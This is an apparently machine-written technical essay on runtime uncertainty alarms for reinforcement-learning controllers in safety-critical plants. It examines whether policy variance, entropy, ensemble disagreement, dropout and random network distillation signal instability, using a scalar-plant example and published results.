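# Runtime uncertainty estimation for reinforcement learning controllers in safety-critical systems

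## Learned controllers, stability and the case for an uncertainty alarm

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller tries actions, usually in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for the results, and adjusts itself until the rewards are high. Engineers have built controllers this way for robots, power networks and fusion experiments. Such a controller can fail when the machine it runs differs from the one it trained on, and a failure can spill a chemical or overload a power line. Runtime uncertainty estimation aims to catch a failure as it develops, while there is still time to respond. As the controller runs, separate software estimates the controller's uncertainty and raises an alarm when the estimate gets too high.

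### The control loop and its training

Control engineers call the physical system the plant. Sensors on the plant produce an observation, the controller turns it into an action, and actuators such as motors or coils carry out the action. The plant's response changes the next sensor readings, forming a feedback loop. In a learned controller, the function that maps observations to actions is called the policy. It is nearly always a neural network, and it outputs either an action or a probability distribution over actions.

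In *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, Degrave, Felici and colleagues (2022) ran such a loop on a Swiss tokamak, a fusion device that holds hot plasma in place with magnetic fields. The observation came from 34 wire loops that measure magnetic flux, 38 field probes and a set of current sensors, and the action was a voltage for each of 19 coils. The controller ran 10,000 times a second, which left the network 50 microseconds per decision. The team trained the policy in simulation and ran it on the device without further tuning. One plasma it held had a vertical instability that grew at a rate above 1.4 kHz, so an uncorrected error would nearly triple in about seven control steps.

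Policy-gradient methods train a policy by making small changes to the network's weights. For each action the policy tried, the algorithm estimates the advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the policy's usual result from that state. It then shifts the weights to make actions with a positive advantage more probable. The weights θ follow the average of ∇ log π(a|s) · A, where π(a|s) is the probability of action a in state s and A is the advantage. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) introduced PPO, which collects fresh data with the current policy in every round and removes the incentive to change an action's probability by more than a set fraction, typically 20%. *Soft Actor-Critic* (Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues, 2018) introduced SAC, which reuses old experience from a stored buffer. SAC also trains a second network, the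 critic, to predict long-run reward, and moves the policy towards actions for which it predicts high reward. Its objective adds a bonus for randomness to the reward, so the policy learns to keep its actions varied while still earning high reward.

For continuous actions such as voltages, both algorithms usually train a network to output the mean and spread of a bell curve over actions. The spread is for exploration during training, and engineers often drop it afterwards. Degrave and colleagues used a third algorithm, an actor-critic method, and sent only the mean to the coils.

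### Stability in a plant with one number

The simplest plant that can show the problem has a single state variable x, the distance from the target. It follows the noise-free rule x' = 1.2x + bu, where x' is the state one step later, u is the action and b is the strength of the actuator. With no control action, x grows by a fifth at every step, much as a broom balanced on a palm tips faster the further it leans.

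Suppose training with b = 1 produced a policy whose mean action is u = −0.9x. The loop then follows x' = 1.2x − 0.9x = 0.3x, and a deviation of 1 shrinks to 0.3, then 0.09, then 0.027. If the actuator then weakens to b = 0.2, the same policy gives x' = 1.2x − 0.18x = 1.02x, and the deviation grows by 2% a step. For any b, each step multiplies the deviation by 1.2 − 0.9b, so the deviation grows when b falls below about 0.22.

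What the loop has lost is closed-loop stability: the property that plant and controller together return towards the target, or stay near it, after a disturbance. The property belongs to the pair, so a change in either one can destroy it. Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, work with a strong version of it, the region of attraction. This is a set of states from which the plant, under a given policy, never leaves the set and eventually reaches the target. (Proofs usually rely on a Lyapunov function, an energy-like quantity that falls at every step.)

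A weaker actuator does not necessarily make the loop unstable. With b = 0.5, the factor is 0.75 and the loop still recovers, but more slowly. Tariq, Barreau and Akhtar (2026), in *Learning Maximal Lyapunov Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning-based Controllers*, scaled the commands of simulated policies by factors between 0.5 and 1.5, or rotated them by up to 40 degrees. In the 55 altered loops they analysed in detail, every starting state they sampled from the region under study still led to the goal.

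A second notion, the recoverable set, contains the states from which some available controller can still bring the plant back without exceeding the actuator's limits. Suppose the actuator in the example can deliver at most |u| = 1. At full effort it reduces the deviation by b at each step, while the plant's own growth adds 0.2|x|, so recovery is possible only while |x| is below 5b. This boundary is 5 for the healthy actuator and 1 for the weakened one. If a disturbance pushes the weakened plant to 0.5, the old policy lets x drift for 35 steps before it crosses the boundary, after which no controller can recover it. Until then, a stronger response, such as u = −6x capped at the actuator's limit, would bring the plant back.

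### Limits and rewards are different things

Staying within limits is different from both notions. If |x| must not exceed 1, the healthy loop violates the limit for several steps while returning to the target after a disturbance to x = 3. The weakened loop, started at x = 0.1, stays within the limit for more than a hundred steps even though it is drifting towards a violation.

Reward can be misleading in the same way. If the controller earns one point for every step with |x| below 1, the weakened loop gets the maximum reward over a 100-step episode, even though |x| ends at 0.72 and is still growing. Xu and Tran (2025) describe a physical example in *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning*. They used REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient algorithm, to train two controllers to balance a pendulum on a cart. They trained one on a detailed model of their laboratory rig and the other on a simplified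 linear model that left out the friction-like damping. Each controller earned one point per step while the cart stayed within 0.2 metres of the centre and the pendulum within 0.2 radians of upright. Both passed the training test in simulation.

On the real cart, the controller from the simplified model failed in three of five runs. In one of those, the pendulum stayed up for almost 30 seconds while the cart drifted further out until it left the track. In the two runs counted as successes, the pendulum stayed upright for over 40 seconds, but the motor jerked back and forth throughout and the system never settled. The controller from the detailed model steadied the pendulum even after taps that tilted it by about 14 degrees.

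Other comparisons also show that a policy can earn a good return without reliably reaching its goal. In a simulated task that starts with the pendulum hanging down, *A Universal Policy Wrapper With Guarantees* (2026) reports a PPO policy with a better average return than a fallback controller, about −625 against −763. The PPO policy reached the goal 92% of the time, while the fallback always did. Tariq and colleagues tested 48 policies from four algorithms, including PPO and SAC, for stability close to the goal. They first corrected each policy so that it commanded no movement at the goal, since training does not ensure this. Thirty-nine policies passed. The nine that failed included all six that SAC and a related algorithm, TD3, had produced for positioning a body in three dimensions. Those six settled near the goal without reaching it, which a reward based on distance hardly penalises.

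### Kinds of uncertainty and kinds of change

If reward is a poor guide to stability, the controller's own uncertainty may be a better one. This uncertainty can be epistemic, which comes from a lack of knowledge and could be removed with more data, or aleatoric, which comes from randomness in the process and remains however much data is collected. Zhang (2026) applies this distinction to local power networks in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*. Ordinary swings in sunshine, prices and demand are aleatoric, and an operator treats them as a standing risk. A storm or cyberattack unlike anything in the training data produces epistemic uncertainty, which an operator should treat as an anomaly.

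The line between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty depends on what information reaches the model. Khan and Šiljak (2026), in *Nothing to Disagree About*, point out that a quantity a model cannot identify from its inputs behaves like irreducible noise to that model, even if someone else could easily measure it. In the scalar plant nothing is random, so any uncertainty about b is epistemic in principle, though a particular network may never be able to reduce it.

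Changes in conditions are also of two kinds. An input shift changes which observations the controller receives but not how the plant responds to actions. A dynamics shift changes how the plant responds to the same action in the same state. For a robot that pushes a block across a table, new lighting is an input shift and a slippery surface is a dynamics shift. For a power network, falsified sensor readings are an input shift, while ageing cables with a higher impedance are a dynamics shift. In the scalar plant, a gust that throws x out to 4 is an input shift if x never exceeded 1 in training. The fall of b to 0.2 is a dynamics shift because, from x = 0.5, the action u = −0.45 used to lead to 0.15 and now leads to 0.51.

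The training algorithm also affects which observations count as familiar. Bykovets, Metz and colleagues (2022) argue in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* that for PPO, only the narrow set of states along the latest policy's paths is familiar. PPO trains only on fresh data, and a network tends to forget states that the policy no longer visits. SAC keeps training on a wider range of states because it stores old experience in a buffer.

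### The monitor

A runtime monitor computes a numerical signal at every step, raises an alarm when the signal crosses a threshold, and triggers a response. Policy variance, the spread of the action distribution that a single policy outputs, is a signal that takes almost no extra computation. Ensemble disagreement, the spread among the outputs of several separately trained networks given the same input, requires training and running all of them. The response may be to call a human operator or switch to a simpler fallback controller that engineers already trust. A safety filter has a related role, but it checks each proposed action against a safety condition and need not use uncertainty. Bykovets and colleagues argue that an agent would be far more reliable if it could indicate high uncertainty and then ask for human help or use a hard-coded policy.

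Jones, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *SAFE-CHEM*, built an uncertainty alarm and a fallback controller for a robot arm that handles vials in a chemistry laboratory. Their 15 networks learned by imitating demonstrations rather than by reinforcement learning, but the monitor would have the same design for a PPO policy. It computes the variance of the networks' proposed actions separately for each of seven action components and compares it with a threshold, which is a chosen quantile of the variances in successful runs. If the variance crosses the threshold repeatedly within a short window, and in more than two components, a rule-based controller takes over and finishes the task. The team tested the method on three simulated tasks and then moved it to a physical arm.

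Designs for reinforcement learning differ mostly in where their signal comes from. Zhang's monitor measures disagreement among critics, which predict future reward, and hands control to a conventional optimisation program when their predictions diverge. It has so far been tested only in simulation. *SEVI* (2026), a method for training robots in the real world, uses a critic that predicts danger. A recovery policy replaces any action that this critic rates as too risky or too unfamiliar, and the original policy resumes control once its proposed actions pass both tests.

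### The case in six premises

A monitor of this kind measures uncertainty rather than stability, so it is useful as a stability alarm only if uncertainty indicates instability early enough and on real hardware. The case for it depends on six premises all being true.

1. The signal measures ignorance. When the action distribution widens or the networks disagree, the cause is a lack of relevant experience. It is not noise in the task, and it is not that several different actions would serve equally well.

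2. Ignorance rises when conditions leave those of training. Khan and Šiljak find two steps inside this premise. The first, which the literature states openly, is that networks disagree more where training data were thin. The second usually goes unstated: something new in the world has to show up as something new in the network's input.

3. Lost stability comes with such ignorance. The signal has to be high when the plant is drifting away from its target and mostly low when the loop is sound. In the scalar example it has to be higher at b = 0.2 than at b = 1.

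4. Engineers can set a threshold with known error rates. They need to know beforehand how often the alarm will sound for nothing and how often it will miss. Zhang, for instance, takes held-out states in which the policy did markedly worse than a reference policy and places the threshold so that the monitor misses only a chosen fraction of them. The premise is that such a figure still holds in operation.

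5. The alarm comes while recovery is possible. Jones and colleagues want the switch to happen before an irreversible event such as a spill. The weakened scalar plant allows 35 steps from x = 0.5. The elongated plasma in the Swiss tokamak would allow far fewer, and the fallback controller needs some of them to do its work.

6. All this holds on the real plant. Simulators supply most of the training data and most of the tests, and real machines have quirks that simulators omit. On the tokamak, a power supply could stick at zero output when its current changed direction. Xu and Tran's second controller balanced its pendulum in simulation and dropped it in the laboratory. The monitor, its threshold and its fallback have to survive the same move.

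## What the variance of a trained policy measures

Relevant experience has little effect on how wide a controller's action distribution becomes during training. This weakens Premise 1, which treats a wide distribution as a sign that the controller lacks such experience.

Papers on reinforcement learning use the word "variance" for several quantities besides policy variance. Gradient variance is the difference between batches of data in the estimated direction for changing the weights. It can make learning unstable, but it stops mattering when training ends. Return variance is the spread in total reward between episodes, and some critics learn to predict the full distribution of that reward, not just its average. Ensemble disagreement is sometimes called variance too, and a reported figure can mix it with policy variance. *Bayesian Controller Fusion* (Rana, Dasagi and colleagues, 2021) combines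 ten SAC policies to control real robots. The combined variance is the average of the ten policies' variances plus the disagreement among their means, so a high value can come from either part.

### The Gaussian policy head

The head, the final part of the policy network, outputs a Gaussian distribution over continuous actions, with mean μ and standard deviation σ. During training, the controller picks the action μ + σξ, where ξ is drawn from a standard Gaussian anew for each action.

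In common PPO code, only μ depends on the observation. σ is a separate parameter, with one value per action component, learned along with the network's weights. Bykovets and colleagues describe their PPO policies this way. Once training ends, σ is constant, so a monitor would read the same value in the scalar plant at b = 1 and at b = 0.2. Entropy, a common measure of how random a distribution is, has the same problem, because the entropy of a Gaussian is ½ log(2πeσ²), which depends only on σ. Premise 1 is therefore false for these policies, and no experiment is needed to show it.

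SAC's head outputs both μ and σ as functions of the state. The action is tanh(μ(s) + σ(s)ξ), where tanh squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1, so a monitor's designer must decide whether to measure the spread before or after the squeezing. With σ = 0.3, the spread of the final action is just under 0.3 when μ = 0 but less than 0.03 when μ = 2, because the squeezing bunches actions together near the limits. A controller pushing its actuators to their limits, perhaps because it is losing control of the plant, would therefore produce a low reading if the spread were measured after the squeezing. Measuring σ(s) directly avoids this.

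Many deployed controllers use only the mean action, as the tokamak team did. *Reinforcement Learning of the Prediction Horizon in Model Predictive Control* (2021), a study of SAC, also set σ to zero for evaluation because the mean action tends to perform better. The network still computes σ(s), so a monitor can read it, but it no longer affects the plant's behavior. *Target Entropy Annealing for Discrete Soft Actor-Critic* (2021) describes the mean and the entropy of a continuous policy as largely decoupled, so two controllers could send identical commands to the actuators and have quite different spreads.

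### How training sets the spread

Suppose that in some state the best action is a*, and that the advantage of any other action a is lower by c(a − a*)², where the constant c sets how heavily imprecision is penalized. If the policy draws its action from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the average loss is c(μ − a*)² + cσ². Training moves μ to a*, which removes the first term. The second term is the loss from the randomness itself, and if nothing counteracted it, training would drive σ towards zero.

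SAC and many versions of PPO prevent this by adding a bonus of β times the entropy. The entropy of a Gaussian is log σ plus a constant, so the best σ maximises

−cσ² + β log σ.

The slope of this expression is −2cσ + β/σ. Setting it to zero gives

σ² = β/(2c).

When β = 0.02, c = 1 gives σ² = 0.01 and σ = 0.1, while c = 0.01 gives σ² = 1 and σ = 1. In both cases the randomness reduces expected return by cσ² = 0.01, which is half of β. Training widens the distribution until the reduction reaches that amount, so a larger σ means that precision matters less in that state. The formula for σ does not depend on how many times the controller has visited the state.

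This could make an alarm go off at the wrong moments. When a robot arm crosses open space, small deviations incur almost no penalty, so c is small and σ is large. When the same arm lowers a vial into a rack, c is large and σ is small. An alarm triggered by high variance would go off while the arm crosses open space but not while it lowers the vial, even if training had covered both movements equally often.

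The formula covers a single decision, but a similar result holds over the long run. Zhu, Gao and Li (2026), in *Wasserstein Policy Gradient for Entropy-Regularized Linear-Quadratic Control*, study a plant that follows x' = Ax + Bu + noise, with costs that grow as the square of the state and of the action. They prove that the best policy, out of essentially all random policies with finite cost, is a Gaussian with covariance

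Σ = (τ/2)(R + γBᵀPB)⁻¹.

Here τ is the weight of the entropy bonus, R is the cost of control effort, γ is the discount on future costs, and P describes how steeply future costs rise as the plant moves away from the target. The bracketed term corresponds to c and combines the immediate cost of an imprecise action with the cost of its consequences.

The state x does not appear in this covariance, so the spread is the same in every state, although the proof allowed it to vary. The noise does not appear either, so a plant with large random disturbances gets the same spread as a plant with small ones, and the spread does not measure aleatoric uncertainty. It cannot measure epistemic uncertainty, because it is positive even though the calculation assumes that A and B are known exactly. *Hamilton-Jacobi-Bellman Equations for Maximum Entropy Optimal Control* (2020) derives a simpler covariance, αR⁻¹,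 for a class of nonlinear plants in continuous time. It depends only on the bonus weight α and the effort penalty R.

The engineer largely determines the overall level of the spread. Bykovets and colleagues object to entropy as an uncertainty measure partly because it depends on the size of the bonus. SAC usually adjusts the bonus during training to keep the policy's average entropy from falling below a target. *Controlling Overestimation Bias with Truncated Mixture of Continuous Distributional Quantile Critics* (2020) reports a rule of thumb that sets this target to minus the number of action components. If we ignore the squeezing, an entropy of −1 per component corresponds to σ of about 0.09. The target would be the same if the policy were trained on a tenth of the data. Any information about experience would therefore have to come from how σ varies from state to state, which c also affects.

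The derivation also assumes that there is one best action and that the bonus does not change the mean, but real tasks can violate both assumptions. If steering left or right around an obstacle works equally well, a policy may spread its probability over both. Bykovets and colleagues point out that a low probability for any single action then does not indicate uncertainty. *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization* (2025) gives a counterexample to the second assumption, a small problem in which only one range of first actions can lead to a reward. SAC's mean settled in the middle of a different range because its value estimates counted future entropy as well as reward, while PPO found the right range. A bonus meant to encourage exploration can thus change what the controller does, and the resulting spread does not indicate the mistake.

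### Away from the training data

The discussion so far covers only states in the training data, but the better argument for the alarm concerns unvisited states. A policy usually starts with a wide action distribution, and training narrows it where there is data. If every state had its own σ, unvisited states would keep their initial width, and a high σ would be a good sign that a state is unfamiliar.

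A neural network, however, uses the same weights for all states, so narrowing the distribution in one region changes it elsewhere too. No training example determines by how much. The value of σ in an unfamiliar state is an extrapolation, which may be high or low.

Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022), in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, found that a policy's variance can be very low in unfamiliar states. They trained a network with a Gaussian head to imitate demonstrations of a robotic hand opening a door. Its variance was small along the demonstrated movements and nearly zero away from them, where it kept falling as training went on. They also fitted a Gaussian process, a statistical model that bases its predictions on similarity to stored examples. Its variance was small near the demonstrations and grew with distance, as an alarm would require.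 The network learned by imitation, without an entropy bonus to keep its variance up, so a SAC policy's variance need not collapse in the same way. But SAC's training doesn't determine σ in states outside its data either.

In *XQCfD*, Palenicek, Vogt and colleagues (2026) call a standard network's predictions outside its training data "undefined" and change the final layer to correct this. The new layer passes the network's features through periodic functions with fixed random weights, which gives the resulting feature vector roughly the same length for every input. With a Gaussian distribution over the final weights, every input starts with the same high variance. Training lowers the variance for inputs that resemble the data, but far from the data the variance returns to roughly its original level.

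Palenicek and colleagues wanted to improve policies first trained on demonstrations, and the layer clearly helped in 6 of 11 simulated manipulation tasks. They measured task success, not how well the variance detects unfamiliar states, so its value for an alarm is still unknown. The layer works on features learned by the rest of the network, so the variance will not rise if those features leave out whatever has changed.

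### Policy entropy as a detector

*Policy Entropy for Out-of-Distribution Classification* (Sedlmeier, Müller and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known direct test. It used PPO on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs and jumps past obstacles to reach a coin. The actions are discrete, so there is no σ, and entropy is calculated as −Σ p log p over the available actions. It is zero when the policy always chooses the same action and highest when all actions are equally likely. The team expected training to reduce entropy in familiar states, leaving it higher in unfamiliar ones.

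They trained 40 policies, each on only four levels, and kept the eight that reached the maximum score. They then used AUROC to measure how well entropy distinguished new levels from training levels. AUROC is the probability that a detector scores a random abnormal case above a random normal one; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. After the first training update, entropy's AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.78 across the eight policies, with a median of 0.74. After the last update it ranged from 0.52 to 0.76, with a median of 0.63. Three detectors that used the game images and ignored the policy had medians between 0.65 and 0.69. Entropy was therefore competitive only in networks that nobody would deploy as controllers, because they had barely begun to learn the game.

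Entropy on the training levels fell during training, as the team had expected, but familiar and unfamiliar levels became harder to tell apart. Sedlmeier and colleagues suggest that the network's early layers at first respond to general features of the image and later concentrate on those that affect the score, so that a change in anything else has little effect on the output. Another possibility is that the policies had learned skills that carried over to new levels. If a policy can jump a gap in one level, low entropy may be appropriate at a similar gap in another, yet the test counted every state from a new level as abnormal. Discarded features would be the more serious problem for safety because they would make the detector miss real dangers, whereas transferred skills would only make it ignore harmless novelty.

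A later experiment on the same game favours the idea of discarded features. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) trained a PPO policy with the coin always at the far right, then moved the coin to random places. The policy kept running right, often past the coin. The team let an expert policy take over whenever the action distribution looked uncertain, as judged by entropy or one of four similar measures. All five measures did better than no help, but asking for help at random moments did significantly better still. When guided by the uncertainty measures, the policy mostly asked for help at the right-hand wall, after it had missed the coin.

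To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two further policies on the altered levels that only decided when to call the expert. The one that received the raw image called for help 11.4% of the time when the coin was on screen and never when it was not. The other, which received only the original policy's internal features, called 6.1% of the time with the coin visible and 13.4% without it. The team concluded that those features did not represent the coin at all. Running right had always been enough during training, so the policy could succeed without learning what a coin looks like. A monitor that reads the policy's output cannot recover information that the network has discarded.

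Broader tests have given mixed results. Bykovets and colleagues compared methods for PPO and found entropy unreliable for telling familiar states from unfamiliar ones. Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*, got better results using entropy and similar scores to decide when to call an expert. These scores clearly beat a learned anomaly detector in 10 of 19 simulated tasks. However, no method came first in more than three tasks, and asking at random was again hard to beat. The team judged each method by the reward it earned after a deduction for the expert's help. A good result therefore means that the expert stepped in at useful times, which is close to what an operator wants, but it doesn't show that entropy detected anything unfamiliar.

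These experiments computed their scores from probabilities over a finite set of choices, but voltages and motor torques are continuous. Recent comparisons of detectors provide little evidence for continuous actions. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, compare eight detectors on nine kinds of anomaly, but none uses the policy's own spread. Their controller is a deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each discrete action and has no Gaussian head. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) includes continuous control, with ten policies for each of three simulated walking or running bodies. Those policies were trained with TD3, so they output a single action and have no spread to measure. The obvious experiment is to alter the inputs or plant of a fully trained SAC policy in a known way and compute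 the AUROC of σ(s), but no such result seems to have been published.

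## Disagreement among several networks

A single network's σ can take any value in an unfamiliar state, because no training example determines it. When the data don't determine the right output, several networks trained separately from different random weights may disagree. This makes ensemble disagreement a better candidate for Premise 1 than policy variance.

### Why separately trained networks differ

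Each network starts with different random weights, so before training it computes a different function of the observation. Training adjusts the weights until the outputs fit the data. Where the data are dense, the trained networks produce nearly the same values. Elsewhere many functions fit equally well, and a network's starting weights and the order of its training examples influence which one it learns. Engineers often add variety by bootstrapping, which gives each network a different random resample of the data.

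However, the networks do not necessarily disagree on inputs far from the training data. Members with the same architecture and training algorithm may extrapolate in the same way and agree on an answer that no data support. High disagreement is good evidence that the data did not determine the answer if the members all had the same target to fit, but low disagreement is much weaker evidence that the data did determine it.

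### Actors, critics and models of the plant

An ensemble can consist of policies (also called actors), critics or models of the plant. For k policies with mean actions μ¹(s) to μᵏ(s), Bykovets and colleagues take the standard deviation across members for each of the N action components and average the results:

U_policy(s) = (1/N) Σⱼ std{μⱼ¹(s), …, μⱼᵏ(s)}.

For critics that predict the future reward V from a state, the formula is simpler:

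U_value(s) = std{V¹(s), …, Vᵏ(s)}.

A dynamics model predicts the next state from the current state and action. For M such models, Mittag and colleagues measure how far the predictions ŝ′ₘ lie from their average s̄′:

U_model(s, a) = (1/M) Σₘ ‖ŝ′ₘ − s̄′‖².

Disagreement among policies would suggest that training did not determine which action to take. Disagreement among critics would indicate uncertainty about future reward, and it can be high even when every policy would choose the same action. It is measured in units of reward, so its threshold depends on how the engineer scaled the reward. Disagreement among models would indicate uncertainty about the plant's next state, but not whether the controller can handle that state.

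In the scalar plant, suppose three training runs produce policies that output −0.8x, −0.9x and −x. Their average is −0.9x, and the loop behaves exactly as before. The standard deviation of the three actions is 0.082|x|.

The actuator strength b does not appear in this expression, so the reading at x = 0.5 is 0.041 whether b is 1 or 0.2. A gust that pushes the healthy plant out to x = 3 raises the reading to 0.245, although the loop returns to the target by itself. The weakened plant, drifting from 0.5 to the edge of its recoverable set at 1, never produces a reading above 0.082. Any threshold low enough to catch the drift would also trigger an alarm after the gust. The signal measures only distance from the target, which the sensor already provides. If the monitor reads the actions after the actuator limit of |u| ≤ 1, the reading falls to zero once x passes 1.25, because all three policies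 then output −1.

Dynamics models do no better if the monitor uses only their disagreement. Suppose three models, fitted to data from the healthy plant, estimate b as 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1. At x = 0.5, with u = −0.45, they predict next states of 0.195, 0.15 and 0.105. These predictions, and therefore their disagreement, do not depend on the actuator's current condition. The weakened plant goes to 0.51, so even the closest prediction is off by 0.315, more than eight times the standard deviation of the predictions.

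Mittag and colleagues found a similar gap. On a simulated lunar lander, disagreement among dynamics models had an average AUROC of 0.720 across all the anomalies, compared with 0.874 for the smallest prediction error among samples drawn from an ensemble. But a monitor can compute disagreement before the plant moves, while prediction error requires the next measurement.

### Cheaper substitutes

Monte Carlo dropout gets several predictions from one network. Dropout is a training technique that switches off a random selection of the network's units at each pass. Engineers normally disable it after training, but for uncertainty estimation they leave it on, pass the same observation through the network many times, and measure the spread of the outputs. Each pass uses a different random part of the network, so the passes act as a rough ensemble.

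Monteiro, Gavenski and colleagues (2026), in *When to ASK*, applied this to PPO policies that cross a grid of ice with holes in it. They switched off a fifth of the units at random, ran 100 passes per decision, and computed two quantities from the action probabilities pᵢ of each pass and their average p̄:

epistemic part = (1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log[pᵢ(a)/p̄(a)],

aleatoric part = −(1/N) Σᵢ Σₐ pᵢ(a) log pᵢ(a),

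where N is now the number of passes. Suppose one pass is certain of going left and another is certain of going right. The epistemic part is then log 2 and the aleatoric part is zero. If both passes give even odds, the values swap.

Monteiro and colleagues base their alarm on the sum of the two parts, which is log 2 in both cases. In general the sum equals the entropy of the averaged probabilities, so adding the parts discards the distinction the 100 passes were meant to provide. When the sum crossed a threshold, a language model chose the action instead. The combination did not improve on PPO for maps of the training size, but it reached a reward of 0.95 out of 1 in tests that transferred policies between sizes. With the largest language model, one tuned threshold was so low that the system consulted the language model at nearly every step, so the reward in that case is weak evidence of how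 well the signal works.

*Confidence-Gated Robot Autonomy* (2026) also suggests that adding dropout passes or ensemble members may change little if the final score is an entropy. For a classifier on EGO4D, a collection of first-person video, dropout entropy led to the same decision to act or defer as the plain entropy of one network in 98.1% of cases, and the entropy of a three-member ensemble did so in 99.5%.

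Masksembles, a method from image classification that Bykovets and colleagues brought to PPO, lies between dropout and a full ensemble. Before training, the engineer fixes a small number of masks. Each mask defines a sub-network by switching off a particular set of units, and the controller uses the same sub-networks throughout training and operation. A setting controls how much the masks overlap, from identical masks, which give a single network, to masks that share no units, which give something close to a true ensemble of smaller networks. One batched pass produces all the predictions.

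Random network distillation measures novelty directly instead of comparing answers. The engineer creates a target network g with random weights, freezes it, and trains a second network f, the predictor, to reproduce g's output on familiar observations. At runtime the signal for an observation o is ‖f(o) − g(o)‖², which should be small for familiar observations and larger for new ones. The target's output has no meaning, but it is useful because the predictor can learn to match it only where it has data.

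In *A Decision Metric for the Use of a Deep Reinforcement Learning Policy*, Selby and Staley (2022) trained such a pair alongside a PPO policy for a version of the arcade game Breakout. Both networks received the image features the policy had learned. Selby and Staley then changed the background from black to progressively lighter greys. The plain method failed to separate the darkest greys from the original black, apparently because the predictor extrapolated too well. Replacing the target's output p with sin(βp) made extrapolation harder, and β = 3 gave the best separation. They chose β using the same kind of colour change that they later tried to detect, and they acknowledge that engineers cannot foresee real changes in this way.

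A novelty detector also raises an alarm in new situations that the controller can handle. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) therefore raise an alarm only if the random network distillation score and a separate measure of action entropy both stay high over a short window. Their robots learned by imitation. They too apply random network distillation to the policy's internal features, which makes the detector less sensitive to irrelevant details. However, as with the coin in CoinRun, it cannot respond to anything those features leave out.

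### Why PPO makes ensembles difficult

In ordinary supervised learning, every ensemble member can learn from the same fixed dataset. PPO has no fixed dataset, because each policy learns from its own recent actions. When PPO updates a policy, it weights each action by the ratio of the action's probability under the new policy to its probability under the policy that chose it. This ratio starts at 1 for a policy's own fresh data but can be far from 1 for another member's data, in which case a few actions with large ratios dominate the update.

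Shitanda, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Policy Diversity in Ensemble Policy Gradient in Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning*, analyse this with the effective sample size, which is roughly the number of first-hand samples the borrowed data are worth. It equals 1/Σ w̃ᵢ², where w̃ᵢ are the ratios scaled to sum to 1. They show that as the ratios move away from 1, the effective sample size falls and their bound on the bias from PPO's limit on changes in probability grows.

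The scalar policies show how quickly this happens. Suppose each explores with σ = 0.1. At x = 0.1, the policies with gains 0.8 and 1.0 have mean actions 0.02 apart, and 1,000 actions from one are as useful to the other as about 960 of its own. At x = 1, the means are 0.2 apart, and the equivalent number falls to about 18. The members can then learn very little from each other's actions, even though their disagreement there is still only 0.082.

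Shitanda and colleagues keep their policies close together by penalizing each policy's difference from a leader. This improved learning in simulated manipulation and locomotion tasks, which was their aim; they did not build a monitor. The strength of the penalty affects how much the policies disagree, so an engineer who used such an ensemble in a monitor would be setting part of its reading by hand, as with the entropy bonus.

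The alternative is to train the members separately. Each then learns well from its own data, but it visits its own set of states and may learn a different strategy. Two such policies can disagree even in a state that both encountered often in training, because they solve the task differently.

### The experiments of Bykovets and colleagues

Bykovets and colleagues tested both arrangements in 2022, using PPO on four simulated bodies from the MuJoCo physics simulator and four Atari games. In the main comparison, each method had four members, masks or dropout samples. During training, each ensemble member acted in its own copies of the simulator, but all members learned from one shared buffer.

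The team recorded familiar states by running each trained policy under normal conditions. For the MuJoCo tasks, they created unfamiliar states by changing gravity, friction or the dimensions of the body. They drew 50 altered configurations and ran the policy for 100 steps in each. For Atari, they took states from recordings of advanced levels that the policies had never reached. The table gives the average reward and the AUROC of policy disagreement.

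| Task | Reward: one ordinary network | Reward: Masksembles | Reward: ensemble | AUROC: Masksembles | AUROC: dropout | AUROC: ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 3,057 | 2,674 | 713 | 0.73 | 0.37 | 0.82 |
| Ant | 5,190 | 4,885 | 989 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| Walker2d | 2,959 | 2,328 | 129 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.98 |
| Swimmer | 179 | 151 | 26 | 0.85 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Seaquest | 3,899 | 3,524 | 123 | 0.79 | 0.91 | 0.51 |
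| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,405 | 1,856 | 210 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.40 |
| Berzerk | 584 | 648 | 260 | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.46 |
| Space Invaders | 866 | 587 | 270 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.47 |

The jointly trained ensembles lost more than half of the reward in every task. Bykovets and colleagues suspect that the shared buffer caused this, since each member learned mostly from actions chosen by other members. The ensembles' best detection scores also came from controllers that barely worked. On Walker2d, the ensemble reached an AUROC of 0.98, but the controller earned only 4% of the normal reward, which makes it useless to an operator. The policy had collapsed, and its normal states varied so little that any other state was easy to distinguish.

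Masksembles kept most of the reward in most tasks and scored between 0.58 and 0.86, though on HalfCheetah it also had wider layers than the other methods. Disagreement among its critics scored between 0.58 and 0.88, about as well as disagreement among its policies. Entropy, which the team could compute only for the Atari games, scored between 0.45 and 0.53. Dropout was erratic, and its score of 0.37 on HalfCheetah means that the passes usually disagreed more under normal physics than under altered physics.

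On Ant, a simulated four-legged body, critic disagreement was high when the body lost contact with the floor, and Bykovets and colleagues describe this disagreement as a measure of physical instability. But the simulator also drops the body from above the floor at the start of every episode, so disagreement was high then too. An alarm based on it would need to ignore normal starts.

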